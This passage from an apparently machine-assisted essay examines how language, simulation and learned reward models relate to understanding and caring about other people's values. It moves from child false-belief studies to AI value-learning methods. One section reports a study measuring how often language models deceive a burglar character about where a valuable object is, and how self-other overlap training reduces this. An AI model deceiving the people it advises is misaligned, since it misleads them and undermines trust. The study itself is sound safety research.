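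A home assistant that worked this way could still be quite helpful. If Maria moved her father's glasses from the table to a drawer while he was out, the assistant could predict that he would look on the table and tell him where they were. But it would overheat Maria's flat, because her mistake about the thermostat concerns how a boiler works, not where something is.

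## What does language add to people's understanding of one another?

Children eventually understand mistakes like Maria's about her boiler. They usually begin to pass explicit tests of false belief between the ages of three and five, while they are learning to use sentences such as "she thinks it's in the drawer". Psychologists have tried for decades to find out whether learning to talk this way helps children understand what others believe.

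In the usual test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, a child hears a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child then has to say where Maxi will look for it. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, reports that none of Wimmer and Perner's three-year-olds passed reliably, compared with 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

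Children with better language skills do better on false-belief tests. In 2007, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Dack combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven and found a correlation of about 0.43, so differences in language account for about 18 per cent of the variation in false-belief scores. Early language also predicted later false-belief understanding better than early false-belief understanding predicted later language. Aalborg University's *Children with language impairment have more difficulties understanding Theory of Mind* describes another meta-analysis, covering 17 studies and 745 children. Those with a specific language impairment scored 0.98 standard deviations below other children their age on theory of mind.

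These correlations could have other causes. A child with poor language may not follow the story. Children also have to hold two versions of events in mind and resist pointing to where the chocolate really is. Devine and Hughes's *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood* found a moderate correlation between false-belief understanding and this kind of mental control across 102 studies. Researchers have therefore looked for people who have had little access to language but are otherwise developing normally.

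### Deaf children and a new language

At least nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom can sign fluently, so many of these children have little access to language in their early years. When Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal tested 26 of them aged 8 to 13, only 35 per cent passed a simple false-belief test. Deaf children whose parents sign generally pass at the usual age, so deafness itself isn't the cause. The wording of the test doesn't seem to be the cause either. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children with delayed language also had trouble with tests that used as few words as possible, and their vocabulary and grammar predicted how well they did.

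Researchers had an unusual chance to study this further in Nicaragua, which had no schools for deaf children until the late 1970s. Most deaf people there grew up with only the gestures they invented at home. When the authorities brought deaf children together at a school in Managua, the children created their own sign language. The first group had few signs for thinking or knowing, but later arrivals learned a richer version of the language.

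Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed adolescent and adult signers for two years in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). Their test, as Scientific American describes it, used pictures of a boy who hides a toy under a bed and another boy who moves it while he is out. Participants chose the final picture, showing where the first boy would look when he returned. Adults who had learned the early form of their sign language used few signs for mental states and didn't show an understanding of false belief, even after some 25 years of social experience. Signers whose language developed during the study also improved on the test.

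That improvement is better evidence than the difference between the groups, because it comes from comparing the same people over time. But this wasn't an experiment, and people who learned new signs had presumably spent time with other signers and could have learned about minds from them in other ways.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested a more extreme case. They studied four homesigners, deaf Nicaraguan adults who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures developed with their families. Each participant first chose the best of three plates, which held one, two and four cookies, and discovered that the four cookies were ceramic. A newcomer then came in, and the participant could earn money by predicting which plate the newcomer would choose. The right answer was the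 plate of four, since the newcomer didn't know those cookies were fake. In a second test, a matchbox contained a key, and participants had to predict that a newcomer would use the matchbox to light something rather than to open a padlock.

| Group | Experience of language | Passed cookie test | Passed matchbox test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | Own gestures only | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | A new language from early childhood | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
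| Hearing adults with little or no schooling | Spanish from birth | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners did well on related tasks. They could say what someone across the table saw, and they could remember what a photograph showed after the scene in it had changed. Their difficulty seemed specific to beliefs.

Begby finds these results hard to believe because homesigners have ordinary friendships and working lives. They make sure someone is looking before they gesture, and repeat or change a gesture the other person hasn't understood, which seems to require some idea of what that person knows. Begby also points out that half of the hearing adults failed the cookie test, although they had spoken Spanish all their lives. If ordinary adults do worse than typical five-year-olds, the test may be measuring something else.

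Begby also objects that the homesigners did far worse than they would have by guessing, but people who overlook the newcomer's ignorance would be expected to choose the plate with two real cookies every time, as all four did. The failures among hearing adults are a more serious problem, and the groups are also tiny. Four of the twelve people in the two groups passed the cookie test, so even if homesigners were no different from the Spanish speakers, all four homesigners would fail it by chance about one time in seven.

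The studies also disagree about which part of language matters. Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl tested 22 deaf Nicaraguans aged 7 to 39 in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006) and emphasised access to sign language by age ten. Begby notes that those who passed and those who failed didn't differ significantly in how much they referred to beliefs and desires, which weakens the idea that signs for mental states make the difference. Five of Gagne and Coppola's six signers had taken the same test about ten years earlier and hadn't improved since. Early access to language probably helps people reason about false beliefs, but these studies can't separate the effect of particular words from that of years of conversation.

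### Teaching children to say "she thinks"

Grammar could help people understand one another because it lets a speaker put one claim inside another. "She thinks it's a rock" can be true even if the inner claim, or complement clause, "it's a rock" is false. A child who has mastered such sentences has a ready-made way to keep someone's belief separate from the facts.

In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello tried to separate the effect of complement clauses from that of conversation. They gave German three-year-olds three training sessions, some with deceptive objects. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* gives the example of a sponge that looks like a rock. Children got better at understanding false beliefs if an adult discussed with them what the objects looked like and what they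 really were, even without using words such as "think". They also improved if they heard complement clauses without any deceptive objects, and they improved most with both kinds of training. Children who handled the objects while the adult said very little did not improve.

Lohmann, Tomasello and Meyer (2012), in *Linguistic Communication and Social Understanding*, concluded that language is necessary for children to make progress in understanding other people. Their experiment doesn't establish this. Three sessions without conversation had no effect, but a child without language might still learn from years of watching people make mistakes.

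Courtney Hale and Helen Tager-Flusberg (2003) trained English-speaking children aged three and four. One group practised complement clauses, another practised false-belief tasks, and a third practised relative clauses, as in "the girl who has the ball". Relative clauses also put one clause inside another, but they don't express anyone's point of view. Only the first two groups improved on false-belief tasks.

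In *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?*, Boeg Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues identify problems with both experiments. The final tests included questions with complement clauses, such as "What did you think was in the box?", so the training might only have taught children to understand the questions. Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement group also heard only two genuine complement clauses. Most of the sentences in their training were direct quotations, such as "The boy says, 'I kissed Grover.'"

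Boeg Thomsen and colleagues ran a more careful experiment with 76 three-year-olds in north-west England. All the children did the same activities about mistakes and disagreements, in eight sessions over four weeks. One group heard only simple sentences, another heard sentences with complement clauses, such as "I thought that the book was in the drawer", and a third heard the same kind of sentence about someone else. The final tests contained no complement clauses. Children who heard "I thought" improved significantly more than those who heard simple sentences.

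This is the best evidence so far that the sentences themselves help. But children who heard about other people's thoughts ("she thinks") didn't improve significantly more than the simple-sentence group, although several earlier studies had suggested that "she thinks" would help more than "I think". The "she thinks" and "I think" groups didn't differ significantly either, so the experiment doesn't show which works better.

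Children can learn about false belief without being trained on complement clauses. In *Conceptual coherence in the child's theory of mind* (1996), Virginia Slaughter and Alison Gopnik gave three-year-olds two weeks of practice with either belief or the related concepts of desire and perception. Both groups got better at false-belief tasks. Understanding what people want and see may therefore help children understand what people believe, though an adult who corrects a child's answers is still teaching through language.

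### Adults who lose their language

Language could help someone acquire an ability that they can later use without it. The best evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke or other brain damage. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 on a man with severe aphasia who had lost most of his grammar but could still solve theory-of-mind problems. Another patient, known as PH, had great difficulty with complement clauses but got almost everything right on false-belief tests, including a nonverbal one about what one person thinks another believes.

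Brain imaging shows a similar separation between language and thinking about other people's beliefs. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes a network of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that responds to both words and grammar, whether people are listening, reading, signing, speaking or writing. When people think about what others believe, this network shows almost no activity and a different one becomes active. Conversely, some genetic conditions cause intellectual disability but leave language largely intact.

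Together with the patients, this is strong evidence that adults don't need to run sentences through their language system to understand one another. It is weaker evidence about children, because the patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the two networks are already separate in young children, and that deaf children deprived of language can still learn mathematics and develop sophisticated knowledge of the world. But the evidence of separation starts at about age four, when many children are already learning to pass false-belief tests, and Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the language areas do before then. Separate networks can also work together, so a child might use one to understand the sentence "she thinks it's a rock" and the other to learn from it.

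Some theorists don't think language and thought are separate. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues from linguistic theory and the philosophy of art that language creates thoughts, mainly so that people can communicate with themselves. This may be true of some thoughts, but it doesn't explain how PH could reason about beliefs with so little grammar.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people think in an inner code that has its own words and grammar and isn't English or any other spoken language. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, takes the abilities of people with severe aphasia as evidence for such a code. If he is right, these patients have lost English but still think in something like sentences. The brain scans don't show whether he is right, and Fedorenko and colleagues treat the question as open. So the evidence from aphasia counts against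 the need for a public language such as English, but not against the need for structured concepts.

### Wants come before beliefs

Nearly all this research concerns false beliefs, which children understand later than desires. Karen Bartsch and Henry Wellman (1995) studied recordings of ten children's everyday speech and found that they began talking about what people want around age two, but about what people think only around age three. The 18-month-olds who handed over broccoli in Repacholi and Gopnik's experiment could take account of someone else's tastes before most children can say much about them.

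Children seem to find beliefs harder to understand than wants because of belief itself, not the grammar used to express it. English grammar could make wants easier to talk about, since speakers can say "she wants the cake" without a complement clause. But in German, "Mother wants Andreas to go to bed" becomes "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed", which has the same grammar as a sentence about what she thinks. Josef Perner and colleagues found in 2003 that German-speaking children still understood such sentences about wants well before similar ones about beliefs.

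There is little direct evidence on whether language helps children understand wants. Begby points out that studies of deaf children often treat theory of mind as a single ability, and Kaltefleiter notes that researchers have rarely examined how language affects children's understanding of the mental states they grasp before false belief. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* reports that deaf signing children acquired theory-of-mind abilities late but in the usual order.

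Before their false-belief tests, Gagne and Coppola had homesigners practise predicting which of two stickers a newcomer would prefer. The homesigners either guessed wrong and lost the reward or predicted a choice different from their own, and Gagne and Coppola think they had no difficulty understanding other people's desires. This is only a hint, because the task was training and a homesigner could get through it without being good at working out what someone else likes.

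The case that language helps people understand one another is therefore much weaker for simple preferences than for false beliefs. But an observer who misses a person's mistake can also misjudge what that person wants, as with Maria's thermostat. The observer might think that a newcomer who reaches for the fake cookies prefers ceramic cookies. Language may thus help people recognise what others want by helping them recognise mistakes, though Gagne and Coppola didn't test this.

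### Words for feelings

Someone who wants to help also needs to know what kind of distress a person is in. If Maria comes home upset, she may be frightened, angry or grieving. Fear might call for protection, anger for an apology and grief for company. An observer who could tell only that she felt bad would not know how to help.

Kristen Lindquist and colleagues (2014) studied three patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean. They asked the patients to sort photographs of faces that showed anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or no emotion. Healthy people of a similar age tended to make a pile for each of these six categories, but the patients sorted the faces roughly into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that people can see whether a face looks pleasant or unpleasant without emotion words, but that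 they can't see anger and fear as separate emotions without the concepts those words support.

If this applies more widely, understanding others without words might reveal whether things are going well or badly for them but reveal little about how. *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs* offers some support. It compared deaf children who had received cochlear implants by the age of 20 months with hearing children. According to their parents, the deaf children were behind even in early skills such as recognising emotions, perhaps because children learn this partly through conversation. However, the finding relies on parents' reports, and deaf children may also miss tones of voice that reveal how someone feels.

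Lindquist's patients may have lost the concept of anger along with the word, which is a good reason not to blame their difficulty on the loss of words. Semantic dementia damages knowledge of things as well as words, so a patient may forget what a corkscrew is for. People with severe aphasia often keep this knowledge, and according to Fedorenko and colleagues, they can still judge what objects and events mean. Testing them on the same photographs would help to separate the effect of losing words from the effect of losing concepts.

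Evidence from other languages also suggests that people can make such distinctions without words for them. Disa Sauter, Oliver LeGuen and Daniel Haun (2011) showed blends of angry and disgusted faces to speakers of Yucatec Maya, who use the same word for both emotions. Like German speakers, who have separate words, the Maya speakers found two faces easier to tell apart when they fell on opposite sides of the boundary between anger and disgust. Words may still make such distinctions easier to learn and remember, especially between feelings such as shame and guilt, whose facial expressions are less recognisable.

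### Promises, consent and fair shares

Some values may depend on language in a more basic way. Suppose Maria tells her father on Thursday that she will drive him to the coast on Saturday. If she then stays at home, she breaks a promise. Staying at home would have been fine if she had said nothing, even if the weather, the car and what each of them would enjoy were all the same. Her words also determine what she has to do to keep the promise.

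Consent works similarly. An injection can be treatment or assault depending on what the patient agreed to. Fairness can also depend on agreeing to a rule. If Maria and a colleague toss a coin for the last slice of cake and she loses, the result is fair because they agreed to abide by the toss. Someone who saw only how much cake each got would think she had been cheated.

The philosopher John Searle made a general argument of this kind in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). A banknote is money because people collectively treat it as money, not because of its physical properties, and Searle held that people need language or something like it to represent this status. Similarly, the sounds Maria makes when she promises something create an obligation only because people recognise them as doing so. On this view, an animal can want its partner to come back, but it can't value the keeping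 of a promise, because promises can't exist without symbols.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume gave what is probably the best counterexample. He observed that two men rowing a boat pull their oars together by agreement, although they have never promised each other anything. If one stops halfway across the lake, the other can reasonably feel let down. They share a commitment, and each can see from the boat and the oars what it requires.

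But the rowers' agreement is about something they are both doing at the time. Without symbols, it would be much harder for them to agree that one will row the other back next Thursday unless it rains, because neither can point to next Thursday or to rain that hasn't fallen. The rowers show that not all commitments need language, but many promises need a shared way to refer to what is absent or merely possible.

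That shared way doesn't have to be an established language. Gagne and Coppola needed the homesigners' consent before testing them. They explained the study in gestures, with a hearing relative present who knew each person's gestures and could confirm that the person understood. Gestures can fairly easily convey a willingness to sit at a table and play a game. It must have been much harder to explain that strangers would read about the results in a scientific journal, and people can consent only to what they have understood.

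A person may not need language to honour a commitment that language created. Someone who made Maria's promise on Thursday and lost the ability to speak after a stroke on Friday might still remember the promise and want to keep it. An observer who didn't know about the promise would see only that this person was determined to get to the coast.

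## Can a system model other people by simulating them with its own machinery?

Maria can predict whether her father will be cold at the bus stop by imagining herself there in his thin coat and assuming that he would react much as she would. This is simulation, which means predicting another agent by running one's own decision or emotional machinery as if in that agent's place. An AI system that could do this might not need a separate representation of what people value, because it could use its own values to model theirs.

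### Theory theory and simulation theory

Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about how people understand one another. According to theory theory, we hold an informal theory of how minds work, with concepts such as belief and desire and rough laws that connect them. One such law is that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. On this view, Maria predicts her father's behaviour from what she knows about minds, much as she predicts her boiler's behaviour from what she knows about boilers.

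Simulation theorists think an observer can do without a theory of other minds because she can experiment with her own. In *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), Robert Gordon describes chess players who imagine the board from the other side and decide what they would play there. They don't need to know any laws about how chess players choose their moves. In the earlier notation, *a* = *f*(*w*, *b*, *s*), theory theorists think the observer has a description of *f*, while simulation theorists think she uses her own *f* and changes its inputs.

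Simulation theorists disagree about whether the observer also needs concepts of mental states. Alvin Goldman argues in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that the observer does need them. On his account, Maria creates pretend beliefs and desires to match her father's, feeds them into her own decision-making without acting on the result, and attributes the result to him. To attribute it, she has to recognise what it is, perhaps a desire to go home, so she needs the concept of a desire.

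Gordon takes a more radical view in *Simulation Without Introspection or Inference from Me to You* (1995). He thinks Maria imagines being her father, so that "I" refers to him within the imagined scene, rather than working out what she herself would feel and then transferring it to him. To find out whether he believes the bus is late, she only has to ask, from his position, whether the bus is late. Her thoughts are about buses and weather, and she needs no concept of a mental state.

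The standard objection to Gordon's account is that Maria eventually has to stop imagining and remember that it is her father who wants to go home. The account seems to leave her with a decision to go home and no way to record whose it is. She does need to record this, but a system can do so without a concept of desire. A conventional chess program searches ahead by choosing the best move for each side in turn, using the same scoring rule for both with the sign reversed for the opponent. It assigns each move to the right player using a single bit that records whose turn it is.

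The bit alone can't represent a player with different aims. If a grandfather is trying to let his granddaughter win, the program will keep predicting that he'll play his strongest move. So Gordon's kind of simulation can work without a concept of desire as long as the other agent wants much the same things as the simulator. To model someone with different wants, the simulator also has to represent how those wants differ from its own.

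There is evidence for both theories. Goldman points to a patient with damage to the insula, a part of the brain, who felt less disgust than other people and had trouble recognising disgust in others, but not most other emotions. This suggests that we use the same machinery to feel disgust and to detect it. Against simulation, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols cited a 1975 experiment in which Ellen Langer sold office workers one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket later wanted more than eight dollars for it on average, while those who had been handed one wanted about two. People who hear about this are usually surprised, but they should be able to predict it if they have the same quirk and are simulating the ticket holders. Simulation theorists reply that reading about a ticket is too unlike holding one, so the simulation starts from the wrong inputs. Goldman also accepts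 that people use general knowledge to choose the inputs, which makes his account partly a theory theory.

### From simulating people to caring about them

A thief could use a good simulation of Maria to predict when she will be out. To be useful for value learning, a system must also have the goal of helping her get what the simulation shows she wants.

Sotala's preference fulfilment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, is that caring about people takes only a small addition to the ability to simulate them. People simulate one another all the time, for example when two of them lift a table and each takes the nearer end without discussing it. The added component makes it rewarding in itself when the simulated person gets what they want. Sotala has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is pleased when a friend who collects them finds a new one, because the simulated friend is pleased. An AI also has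 to simulate people well to follow their instructions, so ordinary progress in AI might supply most of what it needs to care about them.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's social instincts might inform AI safety, replied that one could say the same about any goal. A capable AI will understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", and developers would only have to add a component that makes it value this. Building that component is the hard part. For preference fulfilment, developers would have to identify which of the system's thoughts are simulations of people, and a trained network doesn't label them. They would also have to decide what the system should do when the simulated person is drunk or has been brainwashed.

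Sotala expected a suitable representation to form by itself in systems trained to predict and please people, much as an understanding of language had in large language models. Byrnes thought that such representations probably already existed but that finding one wouldn't tell developers what reward would make a system act on it. Cannell called this problem the hard part of his own proposal. Sotala's hypothesis makes the simulation seem easy to get but doesn't explain how to connect it to the system's motives.

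### Empathy as a generalisation error

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Beren Millidge, 2023) argues that the connection might form without anyone designing it. The brain receives simple reward signals, such as pain or the taste of sugar, but its world model can represent far more situations than the brain can experience. The brain therefore has to learn a reward model that predicts how rewarding an unfamiliar situation would be. An efficient world model will also use much of the same representation for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", since entirely separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the space and data. A reward model that has learned that the agent's own pain is bad will then tend to treat other people's pain as bad too.

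On this account, empathy begins as a mistake in generalising. It should be strongest towards those most like oneself, and Millidge says studies of people find this. Millidge distinguishes empathy from the ability to simulate minds, which any powerful world model should develop because it improves prediction. A purely selfish AI could simulate someone's distress perfectly without feeling anything about it.

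Byrnes objected in the comments that learning should remove the mistake. Suppose, for example, that a world model has one feature that is 1 whenever anyone eats chocolate and another that is 1 only when the agent itself does. The reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. At first the agent has only seen itself eat chocolate, for a reward of 1, and has learned a weight of 0.5 for each feature. When it sees Maria eat some, it predicts a reward of 0.5, but no reward arrives. Repeated corrections move the first weight towards 0 and the second towards 1. Once the weights reach those values, the agent predicts its own rewards perfectly and is indifferent to Maria's chocolate.

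Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with age and repeated exposure. Millidge suggested that where empathy lasts, the brain may check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and supply a real reward or punishment accordingly. This is a large concession because it makes lasting empathy depend on an extra mechanism.

Byrnes developed the objection in a longer reply in 2024. Someone who likes tofu might expect to like feta because it looks similar, but if feta tastes bad to them, they will stop expecting that after one bite. Telling oneself from another person is at least as easy as telling tofu from feta. Byrnes agreed that the concepts still overlap, since the idea of chocolate is the same whoever eats it, but he denied that the shared concept keeps its emotional effect without something to maintain it. His argument seems right for a system that keeps learning and gets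 plenty of feedback. A system that stopped learning early might keep the mistake, but its designers would be relying on it not to learn the difference.

Adults do have empathy, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes another explanation for it. Innate detectors for things like faces and voices switch on a signal that roughly means "this thought is about another person". The brain then briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations, so any feeling still active in its world model is one it associates with that person. A predictor that has learned only from the brain's own feelings also responds to this feeling. Because the predictor doesn't learn during these moments, the lack of a reward can't train the response away.

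The signal is much like the bit in the chess program. It marks a feeling as someone else's without requiring a concept of what a feeling is. Byrnes's model also has a setting for whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding, and so is an enemy's pain. The same simulation can therefore produce compassion or spite. Byrnes calls the specific circuits speculative, and they would need testing in real brains.

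Even a working version would have side effects. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that if a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a person can relieve the feeling either by helping or by avoiding the thought. An assistant with this drive might therefore learn not to check on Maria's father.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Designers could also build the connection in directly. Yoshida and Man (2025) did this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with simulated agents rewarded for reducing their own drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. In their simplest experiment, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has no other source. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy turns low with probability 0.1 at each step, and eating makes it high again. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

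Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One knew only its own energy level, and another could also see its partner's. A third couldn't see its partner's level, but its drive included half of its partner's:

*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

The last version had both the information and the coupling. In 20 training runs of each version, only the ones with coupling learned to keep both agents alive. Seeing that the partner was starving made almost no difference by itself.

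In their model, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food carries a 10 per cent chance that the agent's own energy will drop, which raises its expected drive at the next step by about 0.29. Without coupling, the agent gains nothing from passing the food, however clearly it can see its partner. With coupling, feeding the partner lowers the agent's own drive by half of 2.95, or about 1.47, which is more than the expected rise.

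The coupled agent that couldn't see its partner's energy passed food indiscriminately, while the coupled agent that could see it passed food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low. Seeing the partner's energy made the help better targeted, but the motive to help came from the coupling, which the researchers set at 0.5.

In a further experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from the partner's "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from the partner's internal state. The agent learned to infer its own energy level from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to its partner. When the agent had to carry the food across a small grid, the pair survived for an average of about 2,100 steps with coupling alone and 2,600 to 2,800 when the agent could also observe its partner. With observation but no coupling, they survived for about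 350.

This is close to what Gordon means by simulation. The agent has no word for hunger and no theory of it, and the equation for *D* determines whose hunger the decoded number represents. But the method works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same network for producing expressions. If a partner made the same "face" when full that the agent makes when hungry, the agent would read it as hungry.

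### Inferring another agent's rewards from one's own

An agent can also use simulation to learn about someone whose goals differ from its own, if the goals have a similar structure. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. That person may find it hard to relate to a liquorice lover, but can understand the other's enjoyment by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

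They turned this into a method for inverse reinforcement learning. A learning agent collects pellets of one colour in a grid world, where another agent collects a different colour. A neural network redraws the scene that the other agent sees, changing as little as possible, until the learner would make the same move that the other agent made. The network often recolours the other agent's pellets to look like the learner's own. The learner then calculates how much it would value each move in the redrawn scene, *Q*(*s*, *a*), and takes this as the other agent's value. The reward follows by subtracting the discounted value of the best next move:

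*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *s*′ is the next scene, *a*′ is a move available in it and γ is the discount factor.

The method produces a single reward function, where ordinary IRL allows many, because Senadeera and colleagues assume that the agents are "analogous", meaning that for everything one of them values, the other values something to a similar degree. This assumption plays the same role as fixing β in the earlier examples. If a pellet is worth 10 to the learner, the learner will tend to give the other agent's pellets a similar value, so it would have trouble discovering that the other agent values them ten times as much.

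Where the assumption held, the method did fairly well. In one game the other agent was shut behind a door that only the learner could open. A learner that ignored the other agent opened the door in 44 per cent of games, the two versions of EMOTE in 99 and 83 per cent, and an earlier method based on conventional IRL in 99 per cent. In a harder game, where the door hid only one of the other agent's pellets, the learner that ignored the other agent opened it in 9 per cent of games, the earlier method in 17 per cent, and the versions of EMOTE in 40 and 38 per cent. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among them, as when one agent's goal is to collect objects and the other's is only to explore.

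In these experiments, the researchers also tell the system in advance which part of the world is an agent. Steiner worried that an AI might draw that boundary in the wrong place. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) suggest in *Artificial Empathy* that a system could find agents by checking which parts of the world its own decision machinery can predict. Their system started with the weights of a network trained to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, and a penalty kept its weights close to those values. It then watched an expert that walked to the lower-left edge and a decoy that moved at random, without being told which was which.

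When the system later played the expert's game, it did far better than a random walk and, after 35 episodes, came close to the expert's score. It had therefore learned from the purposeful mover despite the decoy, and had adapted its starting values to a different goal. Kuhn and colleagues compared it with a random walk and the expert, but not with a system that started from random weights, so the result doesn't show how much the system's own machinery helped. They ran the system only five times and haven't tested how well it works when the observed agent is built very differently, as a person would be.

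### Making a language model treat others like itself

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to make language models represent themselves and others more similarly. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who they were about. In one pair, the first prompt has the model planning to steal an object and recommending a room to itself, while the second has Bob planning to steal it and the model recommending a room to him. Training reduced the average squared difference between the activity the two prompts produced in one layer.

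The researchers then tested the models on a story in which the model and Bob, a burglar, both want to steal an expensive object. Only the model knows which room the object is in, and Bob asks the model where to find it. Sending him to a room with a cheap object counted as deception. The researchers trained each model five times and tested each trained version on 250 variations of the story. They also tried a story about a treasure hunt.

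| Model | Deceptive before training | Deceptive when told to be honest | Deceptive after training | Deceptive in treasure hunt after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models had deceived Bob in nearly every treasure hunt, so the effect carried over to the new story in the two larger models but not in the smallest. In another test, the models were still right at least 95 per cent of the time about where Bob thought an object was, so they hadn't simply lost the distinction between themselves and Bob.

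It is less clear that the models had become honest. A model that answered Bob as if recommending a room to itself would name the room with the expensive object, and this would count as an honest answer. In a reply to critics, co-author Vaiana accepted that the activity associated with the self and with honesty was dominating, and said that in some sense this was what the team wanted. He added that the paper was meant to establish only whether the method could remove deception under the conditions the team tested.

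Treating Bob like itself gives the model the right answer here because Bob's preferred object is also the model's. If Bob wanted the cheap object, a model that advised him as it would advise itself would send him to the wrong room. Carauleanu and colleagues suggest future training could increase the overlap between how a model represents its own preferences and its user's. That might make the model's goals more like the user's, but it could also make the model assume the user's goals are like its own. Kuhn and colleagues object that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying which activity represents the self and which represents someone else.

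### An assistant that never feels cold

A simulator typically errs by projecting, or attributing its own values to someone who doesn't share them. The 14-month-olds who gave crackers to an experimenter who liked broccoli may have been doing this. Adults also project. In a 2003 study by Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein, people who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to say that lost hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. Goldman counts such errors as evidence for simulation, because we would expect them if people's own states leaked into their predictions. A theory theorist could answer that people just assume by default that others are like them.

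This assumption can often work for people because their bodies and needs are similar. An AI may share few of our needs, and a commenter on Millidge's essay worried that it would lack the "common currency" of experience that lets people feel one another's pain.

Suppose Maria's father is alone in the flat and asks the assistant whether to turn on the heating. It would cost €4 for the evening and warm the room to 20 degrees. The value of doing so, in euros, might be

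*V* = *k*(20 − *T*)² − 4,

where *T* is the present temperature and *k* measures how much the cold matters. The assistant cares about saving money but doesn't feel cold, so its own *k* is zero. If it puts itself in his place at 16 degrees, it gets −4 and advises him to leave the heating off. Imagining the scene more vividly won't help, because the answer is −4 at any temperature. Pretend inputs can correct for a difference in someone's situation or beliefs, but here the assistant's way of evaluating the situation is different from his.

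If he turns the heating on anyway, the assistant has to explain his choice using the wants it has itself. It might conclude that he doesn't know the price, or that he likes the sound of the boiler.

To correct the error, the assistant first has to learn that cold is bad for him. It could do this by analogy, as in EMOTE, and treat a cold room as something like a low battery. It would then infer that he wants to avoid cold, but it would estimate how strongly he wants this from how much it minds a low battery. His own choices are better evidence of how much he minds cold. If he pays for heating at 16 degrees, then 16*k* is more than 4, so *k* is above 0.25. If he declines at 18 degrees, then 4*k* is less than 4, so *k* is below 1.

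At 15 degrees, the warmth is worth at least €6.25 to Maria's father, so the assistant should recommend turning on the heating. At 17 degrees, the warmth is worth between €2.25 and €9 to him, so the assistant should ask him. The assistant still weighs warmth against money with its own decision-making, but *k* is part of a small theory of Maria's father that it could not have got by imagining itself in his place.

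The estimate also depends on why he made those choices. If he left the heating off at 18 degrees to save Maria money, the true *k* could be higher than 1. If the cold can harm him before he feels it, even a perfect simulation of his feelings would lead to the wrong advice about his health.

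## Do neural networks form concepts of value without being given them?

The assistant's designers wrote the variable *k*, which measured how much the cold mattered to Maria's father, into a formula. A neural network trained only to predict what people do isn't given such a variable, but training might still produce one that functions the same way. Researchers have looked for such variables in small networks trained on the behavior of simulated agents and in large language models.

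### ToMnet

The best-known early attempt is DeepMind's *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), which trained a network called ToMnet to predict how simulated agents would behave in small grid worlds. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes a model of how agents make decisions, ToMnet had to learn how agents behave from records of what they did.

It has three parts. The character net reads an agent's past episodes, turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together to get a summary of the agent:

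*e*(char) = *f*(episode 1) + *f*(episode 2) + …

The mental-state net combines this summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode to produce a second list, *e*(mental). The prediction net uses both lists and the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the objects it will consume and where it will spend its time. All three parts learn together from the errors in these predictions. For a new agent, ToMnet computes a new summary but keeps the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

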